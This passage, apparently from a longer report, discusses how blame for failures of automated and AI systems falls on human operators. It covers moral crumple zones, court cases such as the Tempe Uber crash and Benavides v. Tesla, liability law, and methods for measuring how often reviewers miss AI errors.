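Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed meaningful human control as a standard for designing and running a system. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises its two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons. "Tracing" requires a responsible person or institution to understand the system's capabilities and effects. If a clinician signs letters produced by a tool that nobody at the hospital understands, the clinician is "in the loop", but the tracing condition is not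 met. An automatic shutoff valve might meet both conditions with no operator present.

The tool that drafts discharge letters can illustrate how these ideas differ.

| Idea | Who is rightly responsible | What might happen with a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody | The tool develops an error that neither its developer nor the clinician could have foreseen or noticed |
| Moral crumple zone | Largely people other than the operator | The hospital allows 20 seconds a letter, and the public blames the clinician who signed |
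| Scapegoating | Someone other than the person accused | Managers who ignored a known fault accuse the clinician to protect themselves |
| No meaningful human control | The idea doesn't settle this | The tool ignores an allergy that any clinician would take into account |

Scapegoating can be part of a moral crumple zone, but Elish considers her concept broader. Scapegoating requires a manager to choose someone to blame, whereas a certification rule or a job description can lead to an operator being blamed without anyone making that choice.

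Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later divided responsibility gaps into four kinds, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* also describes. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In the two accountability gaps, moral and public, nobody can explain why the system did what it did. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. The last kind matters most for hazard logs, because listing a reviewer who lacks the means to find an error makes it look as though somebody could prevent the harm.

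### When the operator is at fault

Operators sometimes deserve blame. *What's my role?* treats Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, as blameworthy for failing to monitor the road, and Uber's self-driving unit as morally responsible for its poor safety culture. It is more lenient about the unit's inadequate risk analysis, which it says may have been involuntary because the organisation feared for its survival. This seems too generous. Commercial pressure makes a decision harder, but seldom involuntary. Anyone who excuses managers because of it should also give some weight to the monotony of a safety driver's job.

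Elish's argument allows for real mistakes by operators. She writes that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island undoubtedly led to the accident and made it worse. Finding a driver seriously at fault also doesn't reduce her employer's fault, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

Some later uses of the concept are harder to defend. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the safety driver as a moral crumple zone whether or not her actions helped avoid the failure. If the term covers every operator who gets blamed when a complex system fails, it doesn't help distinguish fair blame from unfair blame. It is more useful if it refers only to blame beyond what the operator's control justifies.

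### Where the blame belongs

Critics can also object that Elish identifies misplaced blame without explaining how to place it correctly. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) helps explain how the mistake arises. The nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, and a failure to intervene is easier to notice than a bad decision made in an office years earlier. The paper argues that this operator is often not the most culpable person, but that generalization isn't enough to determine who is most culpable in a particular case.

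*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) measures an operator's causal responsibility by how much they contribute beyond what the automation would have done alone. Suppose an alert is so much more reliable than the operator's own judgement that the operator should always obey it. The operator then only passes on the machine's decision and has no causal responsibility for the result under this measure. If the alert is wrong one day, people may still blame the operator, even though they followed the best available policy.

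The model is based on what a rational operator would do, so it doesn't excuse someone who contributes nothing because they aren't paying attention. But it can only be used to work out how much responsibility to take away from the operator, not who should have it instead. The Three Mile Island commission had to settle that by finding out who knew about each problem and who could have fixed it. This took months, and no definition could have replaced it. Elish's concept is still useful as a reason to begin such an inquiry, because people can recognise that blame is misplaced before they know where it belongs.

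### Blame as a reason to take care

If operators expect someone else to take the blame, they may become less careful. Susienka, writing in *Philosophy of AI*, has a deeper objection to leaving no one responsible. When an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, Susienka argues, the patient deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for that patient's life. Susienka thinks someone should bear the moral weight of such a decision even if a machine could make it just as accurately.

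Neither point justifies blaming operators for what they can't control. The threat of blame can make people more careful only if greater care would change the result. It may have more effect on the managers who decide how many people watch a system and how long they work. Susienka's argument also requires a person who actually decides, and an employee who signs a refusal without seeing the patient's file bears its moral weight only formally.

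*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and AI, warns that operators can suffer moral injury, lasting distress over their part in something terrible, when society blames them alone. Some of these operators understand the situation but feel unable to change it. Others have too little time, have the wrong information, or are slow to intervene because the system has previously worked well.

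An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that Elish's account leaves out what operators do on ordinary days. They constantly correct small errors and prevent failures, and people then credit the AI with the resulting reliability. This mistaken credit can weaken a safety case, because a manager who sees few accidents may conclude that the system needs fewer people watching it, even though those people are the reason for the good record.

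### When people blame the machine

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the mid-1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, a software error caused the machine to deliver a dose while displaying that it hadn't. The New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake" in its headline, and the manufacturer faced many lawsuits.

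Elish uses the case to show the limits of her concept. The technicians couldn't have known about the malfunction unless patients told them they were in pain. The public also didn't learn of the accidents until nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after highly publicised accidents, before anyone has investigated properly.

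A machine can also absorb blame that would otherwise fall on a person. In a 2020 experiment, Hohenstein and Jung had people converse through a messaging app, with an AI suggesting replies to some of them. When a conversation went badly, people held their partner less responsible if the AI had been involved. The researchers called the AI a moral crumple zone, which reverses the roles in Elish's original claim. Blaming the machine isn't necessarily fairer. "Computer mistake" is a poor description of the Therac-25 accidents, for example, because people wrote the software, tested it and decided to sell it.

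### Whether a log entry names the culprit in advance

The row in the hospital's hazard log lists a clinician as the measure against wrong doses, so any wrong dose that reaches a patient is one the clinician let through. This is true whether reviewers catch 99% of the tool's errors or 10%. In either case, an investigator would find that all of the accidents involved a human mistake.

So the log does show in advance who will have failed, but only in the engineer's sense of failure. A hospital that assumes its clinicians will catch nine errors in ten also expects them to miss one in ten, so it can't reasonably treat each miss as misconduct. If they miss far more than that, the mistake was in the analyst's estimate. But anyone who trusts the log will blame the extra misses on carelessness, and a larger overestimate will make the clinicians look more careless.

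Whether it is unfair to blame them depends on whether they had the means to do what the log assumed. A tank operator who ignores a clear alarm, despite having practised the response and having plenty of time to act, has failed in a duty they could easily have met. The log was right to list this operator, who is not a moral crumple zone. A reviewer with one minute for a ten-minute check and a naviHealth employee who could see that a prediction was wrong but risked dismissal for departing from it are in a very different position.

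Tempe falls between these cases. Vasquez could have watched the road that night, but it was unrealistic to count on every driver in the fleet to do so through months of uneventful laps.

People can also become a moral crumple zone without receiving any risk credit. A regulator told the Three Mile Island commission about a "mindset" in which leaving the operator out of a safety analysis was considered cautious. The commission explained that this assumed operators could only make things better. The formula for layers of protection also leaves out harmful overrides. At Three Mile Island, such an override caused most of the damage, and the operators took much of the blame even though a safety analysis that left them out would not have relied on them.

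A formal duty to intervene is therefore enough to expose someone to blame, and a log entry adds a written expectation that they would succeed. A better record would help distinguish neglect from an impossible task. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* gives the example of a log that preserves both the decision and what operators could see when they approved it. For the discharge letter, that would mean recording whether the original prescription was on the clinician's screen and how many other letters were waiting.

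## Who is blamed: experiments, prosecutions and liability law

Elish based her argument on a handful of accidents and on news coverage she selected herself. Psychologists have since tested parts of it by giving hundreds of people descriptions of the same accident with a few details changed. Court cases are less controlled than these experiments, but they show who went on trial and who paid.

### When a driver and an automated car both err

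Awad and Levine (2020) ran the best-known experiments, in which Americans read about fictional crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the first one's mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. Participants rated the blame and causal responsibility of the human, and of the car or its maker, on scales from 0 to 100.

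When only one driver erred, that driver got most of the blame. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average ratings. When a human overrode a machine that was driving correctly and killed the pedestrian, the human scored 87 and the car or its maker scored 16. When the machine made the harmful override, the car or its maker scored 84 and the human scored 19.

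But when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, as happened in Tempe, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

| Experiment | Participants | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short written scenarios | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Same scenarios, compared with cars that have one driver | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Car must hit either one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
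| 4. Scenarios presented as news articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. News articles, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The second experiment comes closest to what Elish describes. Participants gave a fully automated car that hit the pedestrian a blame score of 76. When a human supervisor also failed to act, the machine's side scored 60 for the same mistake. Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the human without blaming the machine less.

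The fifth experiment deserves the most weight as a guide to public opinion because its sample was the most representative. The car or its maker scored about 66, and the human scored less than three points more. This small gap gives little support to Awad and Levine's worry that juries will let manufacturers off when a driver also erred.

### Whether blame follows control

Elish's claim is also about whether the blame matches the operator's control. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested this with 250 people. In their scenarios, a car drives itself for a long time and then suddenly signals the driver to take over. The driver fails and the car crashes. Some participants read that the driver had been paying attention, and others that the driver had been distracted, either by choice (for example, looking for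 a podcast) or because their mind had wandered.

Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they held distracted drivers about ten points more responsible than attentive ones. This is reasonable for a driver who chose to look for a podcast and so caused their own loss of control. It is harder to justify for a driver whose mind wandered during a monotonous task, yet participants blamed both about equally. They also didn't shift any blame to the car or its manufacturer when the driver was less able to act. Overall, the manufacturer scored roughly 56 points lower than the driver.

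*Don't blame me* (2026) found something similar when 274 people supervised a simulated drone. A support system left some of them with six possible actions in each emergency and others with only one. Participants with one option held the AI and its developer no more responsible than those with six did.

The pattern also appears in office work. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, ran four experiments about a bank team that mishandled loans, in which it was unclear who was at fault. Participants rated a human whose teammate was an AI 7 to 14 points more responsible than one whose teammate was human, even when they imagined being that person. They seemed to see the AI as less free to act differently, so they held the human more responsible. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, which gave them more freedom in how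 to analyse the results.

### When people blame the AI or the company

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, participants rated the company's responsibility at 70 points on average, the AI's at 49 and the patients' at 43. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) presents a case in which a user tells an AI to make money and the AI hacks into bank accounts. Participants judged the AI more severely than the user and thought it was much better able to foresee the result.

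People also hold the human less responsible when the AI does more of the work. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* varied how much an AI contributed to a legal decision. As the AI's role grew from small to large, the human's average responsibility rating fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8.

These results may be compatible with the driving experiments. The drivers had to supervise the AI, whereas the patients and the user did not. In the legal experiment, the human had less authority in the versions where the AI did more. A formal duty to intervene may therefore attract the blame, as Elish's account suggests, but none of these studies tested the effect of that duty separately.

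Blaming an AI also creates a problem in court, because an AI can't be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault among a victim, an AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one of two cases. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

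Suppose a juror assigns 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the company's AI, and the AI is then removed from the case. If the company answers for its AI, its share rises to 55% and the other two stay the same. If the juror scales up the three remaining shares in proportion, they become about 12%, 47% and 41%. One participant who started from these figures ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell even though the AI was its own.

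In 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, the company took on noticeably less than the AI's full share of the blame. Simple rescaling explains most of these cases. In 27%, the victim or user received more blame than rescaling would give them, and the company received less. The experiment tests Elish's claim only indirectly, because its users prompted an AI rather than officially supervising it. For victims, even a small shift in blame can mean losing all compensation, because some American states deny it to anyone who is even slightly at fault.

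### Mock jurors and the radiologist's missed diagnosis

A reviewer faces a risk that a driver usually doesn't, because a lawyer can show the jury exactly what the AI recommended. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on this risk by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in NEJM AI. The 1,334 American adults in the experiment read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In one version, the radiologist used no AI. In the others, an AI had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and some of these versions included the AI's error rates.

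When the AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 73% of participants sided against the radiologist, compared with 56% when there was no AI and 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too. Each group had only about 130 people, so the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. A radiologist who misses something is therefore much worse off if the AI caught it, and gets little or no protection if the AI missed it too.

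Blaming a radiologist who ignored a correct warning can be fair, but jurors who know that the patient was bleeding may overestimate how convincing the warning was. If only one flag in 20 is right, dismissing one may have been sensible. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they were given the AI's error rates. If jurors don't have that information, a radiologist who fears a lawsuit is safest following up every flag, including the many false alarms.

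A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified*, asked 282 people about a radiologist who missed an abnormality after reviewing a scan either once or twice. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist who reviewed the scan once had failed in their duty, but only 53% thought so of the one who reviewed it twice, although the mistake and the harm were the same. A hospital could therefore require a second review to protect itself in court without knowing whether that review catches more errors.

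### The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez

Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family soon after the Tempe crash (Fortune, 2019), so no civil court decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

The criminal case took more than five years. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because they had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. On 4 March 2019, Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, announced in a one-page letter that she had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

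Polk may have been right about the law. Several managers made the decisions that left Vasquez without backup, and it can be hard to hold a company criminally liable for decisions divided that way. But Polk cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about the company's poor safety culture, and she didn't publish her reasoning, so nobody can assess it.

Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In Arizona, a person commits this offence by causing a death through failure to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk, when that failure is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. The prosecution argued that a driver must control the car safely whatever technology it has, and that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports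 that the court heard she had been streaming a television programme.

The defence said she was only listening to the programme and was looking at work messages on a second phone. If so, her conduct was less blameworthy but just as dangerous. Her lawyer also argued that Uber shared the blame because putting her in the car alone made a crash inevitable.

No jury considered these arguments. On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains that the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

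In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore establishes that Vasquez behaved recklessly, but not how much responsibility she bore for Herzberg's death. Prosecutors charged no one else over the crash.

### Two Tesla crashes

In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when his Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit another car, killing both people inside. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel, but crash data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash, which suggests that a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention.

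Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter and did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest in 2023, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and received two years of probation. As in Tempe, the plea meant no jury had to decide how much an attentive driver could have done or whether the company had encouraged too much trust in its system.

A civil jury did consider such questions in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

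Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had misled them about what it could do. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

Although Tesla had the smaller share of the fault, the jury ordered it to pay $42.6 million as its share of the compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Most of the money was a penalty for Tesla's own conduct, so the case fits the moral crumple zone less well than the percentages alone might suggest.

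The award may still be overturned or reduced. The trial judge upheld it in February 2026, but Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July and afterwards listed the appeal as pending. It objects that the verdict would require car makers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. For Tesla's $42.6 million in compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million.

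### British immunity for the user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 partly settles who is to blame before a crash happens. It creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who sits where they could operate the controls while an authorised self-driving feature drives the car. This person is generally immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving, but remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance and the car's condition.

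A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car drives. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it gives them false or misleading safety information. An earlier law from 2018 requires the insurer to pay people injured by a car that was driving itself, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

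The immunity applies only in a car that the government has authorised as self-driving, which requires that the car can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene. If a company's safety case gives risk credit to a monitor, that monitor is therefore not a user-in-charge and has no immunity. The Act would not protect a safety driver like Vasquez. This boundary is sensible because it prevents a company from selling a car as self-driving while relying on its owner to prevent crashes.

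The boundary is less clear when the car asks the person to take over. Their immunity ends after a set transition period, even if they have not taken control. The car must give them enough time to prepare, but someone who has been reading for an hour may take the wheel before they understand the traffic. If regulators allow too short a period, the law could shift blame back to the user when they are least able to act. No court has tested this, because the government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

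### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems. Manufacturers are strictly liable, so an injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if a company refuses. They can also presume one if it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

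The most important rule for human oversight is that a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. Suppose a defective AI tool writes a tenfold dose in a discharge letter, a clinician carelessly signs it and the patient suffers €100,000 of harm. The developer can be liable to the patient for the full amount, although national law may let it recover part of this from the hospital.

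The developer might still argue that its tool isn't defective because nobody should expect a drafting tool to be safe without a clinician's review. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. According to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But courts will have to decide how many errors a tool may make before it counts as defective, and whether evidence that clinicians often miss those errors matters.

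The directive also has gaps. It allows courts to reduce compensation because of the victim's own fault, so a driver injured while supervising their own car may still bear much of the loss. It covers death, injury, and certain damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. A person who is refused a loan because a reviewer approved a wrong score must rely on other laws.

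American law also protects some supervisors by making employers liable for their employees' faults. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold for making the employer liable for all the damages. An employer therefore can't always reduce what it owes by persuading a jury to blame its own reviewer.

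### How far the evidence supports Elish

The American criminal cases fit Elish's prediction about who gets the blame. In both Tempe and Gardena, prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat and not the company. The cases are much weaker evidence that this was unfair, since both drivers could have paid attention and apparently didn't. They are also just two famous cases. Companies don't always escape blame, since the Paris court convicted Air France and Airbus.

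Civil liability is weaker evidence for her argument. An injured person has good reason to pursue a company that can pay, and employers must usually pay for their employees' mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research in which jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. But an out-of-court settlement like Uber's can compensate a family and leave the operator as the only person with an official finding against them, so the operator can take most of the public blame even without having to pay.

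The evidence on public opinion supports a narrower claim than Elish's. People tend to blame a human supervisor somewhat more than the machine when both fail, and Beckers and colleagues' results suggest that they make little allowance for the supervisor's reduced ability to act. The size of the effect varies greatly, and people often blame the company or the AI more when the human had no duty to supervise. Most research on supervisors is about drivers. People also seem to blame radiologists more when an AI was right, but participants in the NEJM AI experiment weren't asked to divide the blame between the radiologist, the hospital and the AI's developer. Elish's claim therefore remains largely untested for the reviewers who appear in hazard logs.

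## What would have to be shown before oversight earns credit

If a reviewer had no way to catch an error, it is unfair to blame them for missing it and wrong to credit them with stopping it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, connect these two judgements. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have:

- causal power, meaning they can change the system or its effects enough to avert the harm;
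- epistemic access, meaning they know enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that averts it;
- self-control, meaning they can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive;
- fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their proper weight.

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also their conditions for moral responsibility. A reviewer who lacks any one of these is neither a barrier nor a fair target for blame. A reviewer who has all three but doesn't care about the risk may deserve blame, but still isn't a barrier.

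The distinction Sterz and colleagues draw between self-control and fitting intentions helps clarify the dispute about the Tempe safety driver. They describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles. If the job is so dull that a normal person can't help daydreaming, the overseer lacks self-control. An overseer who decides to watch television lacks fitting intentions.

Causal power can also be an illusion. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that is broken or actions that the workplace ignores by default. The naviHealth employees whose superiors rejected their requests for longer stays seem to have been in this position. In the drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me*, participants without a meaningful choice also felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash.

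The four conditions help explain why reviewers fail, but they don't show how often. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because different jobs require different levels of knowledge and power. A clinician with good intentions, plenty of time and the prescription on the screen may seem to meet every condition and still miss a third of the wrong doses, which an assessor could discover only by counting the missed errors.

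### Questions about a hazard-log entry

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube and colleagues propose more practical preconditions. To notice a problem, overseers must have the right information, detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible at the time. The table adapts both sets of conditions to the clinician who checks AI-drafted discharge letters.

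| Question for the hospital | Answer that supports credit | Answer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Which error must the clinician catch? | A dose that differs from the prescription | "Any problem with the letter" |
| Is the necessary information available? | The original prescription appears beside the letter | The screen shows only the draft |
| Will the clinician notice the error? | The doses stand out, and there is time to compare them | The dose is on page two, and the clinician has 20 seconds |
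| Will the clinician interpret it correctly? | Training included wrong doses the tool had written | Training covered only how to use the tool |
| Can the clinician stay attentive? | Review sessions are short, with breaks | Clinicians review letters for hours after a full clinic |
| Can the clinician stop the harm? | No letter leaves without a signature, and corrections are easy | Unsigned letters go out automatically after an hour |
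| Does the clinician have reason to act? | Nobody loses pay for slow reviews or overrides | A bonus depends on the number of letters cleared |
| What share of these errors do clinicians miss? | A recent test result | "Our clinicians are highly trained" |

The last question determines how much credit to give oversight. The others can rule out credit before anyone runs a test, and can help explain a bad result.

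Writing down the answers can also reveal problems. Gaube and colleagues tried their documentation template on four uses of AI, including hiring. Filling it in for the hiring case revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. A log entry of just "two reviewers" would have hidden this risk.

Intentions are the hardest condition to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Poorly designed jobs can also cause harmful overrides because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, some people may change outputs just to feel needed.

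### Measuring misses in service

Many airports already measure how often their security screeners miss rare threats. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image. The screeners' miss rate is the share of planted items they don't report.

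Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' results on planted images predicted their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, where people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that the planted images measure a relevant skill, but it doesn't show that screeners miss the same share of planted and real items.

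A hospital could plant wrong doses in the same way, as long as its software restored the correct dose before a letter went out. The hospital would learn only about the kinds of error it had thought to plant.

A blind second reading can find other kinds of error. A second clinician works from the patient's records, without seeing the tool's draft or the first clinician's decision, and the hospital compares the results. Suppose it does this for 3,000 letters, and the tool made errors in 30 of them. The first clinicians corrected 20 and missed 10. If the second readers find only 5 of those 10, because the rest are hard to spot, the hospital will calculate a miss rate of 5 out of 25 known errors, or 20%, when the true rate is 33%. At eight minutes a letter, the second reading also takes 400 hours.

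Auditing only the accepted cases takes less work. Suppose clinicians correct 150 of 10,000 letters and accept the other 9,850. An auditor checks a random 600 of the accepted letters and finds three errors, which suggests about 49 errors among all 9,850. The estimated miss rate is 49/(49 + 150), or about 25%. Because this estimate rests on only three errors, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 49%. The auditor should also check the 150 changed letters, because some changes may be harmful overrides.

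### How many planted errors a claim needs

If reviewers' true miss rate is *m* and they catch errors independently, the chance that they catch all *n* planted errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*

With no misses, a claim of 0.1 therefore needs about 30 planted errors, and a claim of 0.01 needs about 300. Each miss raises the number required, as these exact figures show.

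| Planted errors missed | Needed to support a miss rate of at most 10% | Needed to support a miss rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The hospital has to choose the size of the test in advance. Otherwise, it could keep planting errors until the result looked good enough. Good reviewers can also easily fail a small test, since a team that misses 5% of errors has only about a 21% chance of catching 30 out of 30.

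Thirty errors are enough only for the mix of errors, reviewers and working conditions tested. If the 30 are ten wrong doses, ten missing allergies and ten wrong patients, reviewers who catch all ten wrong doses could still have a miss rate of up to 26% for that kind of error.

Judging one screener takes many more planted images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% on average. This means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. They cite advice to aim for at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone. By the standard formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*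 also recommends a large, representative library of threat items, since some items and bags are much harder than others.

### Why planted errors may overstate vigilance

The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew the system was monitoring them. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose results fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise them for their scores. People may concentrate harder under these conditions than in a hospital that ran a test only once.

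Reviewers may also be able to tell planted errors from real ones. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of planted images to contain artifacts and look unrealistic. Such images could also be harder to interpret, so a test that uses them could overstate or understate how well reviewers detect real errors. But a reviewer who learns to recognise planted errors can pass the test without getting better at finding real ones.

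Planting errors also makes errors more common. At the airport, the system planted items in 2.9% of bags, far more than would contain a real bomb or gun. Suppose a hospital planted enough errors to raise the share of faulty outputs from 0.1% to 1%. If its reviewers adjusted to the error rate as in the earlier worked example, the hospital would measure a miss rate of about 37%, but the miss rate could return to 72% after the test.

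But if the hospital planted errors permanently, 37% would be the right figure, because reviewers would always be working at the higher error rate. This is one reason airports use planted images all the time. Permanent planting also increases false alarms, in the same example from about 100 to about 1,500 per 100,000 outputs.

### Attempts to make reviewers better

One popular idea is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer. Otherwise, as Sterz and colleagues explain, a judge who sees a high risk score may pay more attention to evidence that supports it. Green cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that prompting people to think first can reduce overreliance on AI. But in the 2026 heart-sound experiment, participants who answered first did worse than the others when all the recommendations were wrong.

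The difference may depend on how well people can judge for themselves. Many of the heart-sound participants found the recordings hard to interpret, so their first answers gave them little reason to resist the AI. Reading a dose from a prescription is much easier. But a clinician who writes down every dose before seeing the draft has already done much of the work the tool was supposed to save them, and Sterz and colleagues note that people are less accepting of systems that make them think first.

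*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a different approach. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI evaluated six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The researchers calculated both from the ratings of three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

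This result is promising, but the score isn't a miss rate, and the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light is itself an automated check, so if it produces most of the effect, much of the risk credit belongs to the three models and not to the physician. An error that all three models miss might get a green light, which could make the physician more likely to accept it.

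Explanations have a weaker record. Kasneci and Kasneci report that they don't consistently bring people's reliance on AI into line with its accuracy. Gaube and colleagues cite one experiment in which correct, explained advice helped physicians who weren't specialists in reading X-rays. They also cite another in which explanations didn't reduce the harm from wrong advice about job candidates. The second result matters more for a safety case, because a reviewer needs help most when the advice is wrong.

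Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. To avoid making it even harder to disagree, employers would have to require this for acceptances as well as overrides, which would make reviews longer.

Training seems most useful when it exposes people to the system's actual errors, which Sterz and colleagues say can help them recognise such errors later. But Green argues that training can't eliminate automation bias, and Qazi and colleagues' trial supports his argument, since its AI-trained physicians still missed a large share of errors.

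Employers can also change which cases people see. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that calculate a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system decides alone. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this made decisions more accurate. But nobody reviews the cases where the set has only one answer and it is wrong, so a safety case can't give the person credit for those.

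### Green's burden of proof

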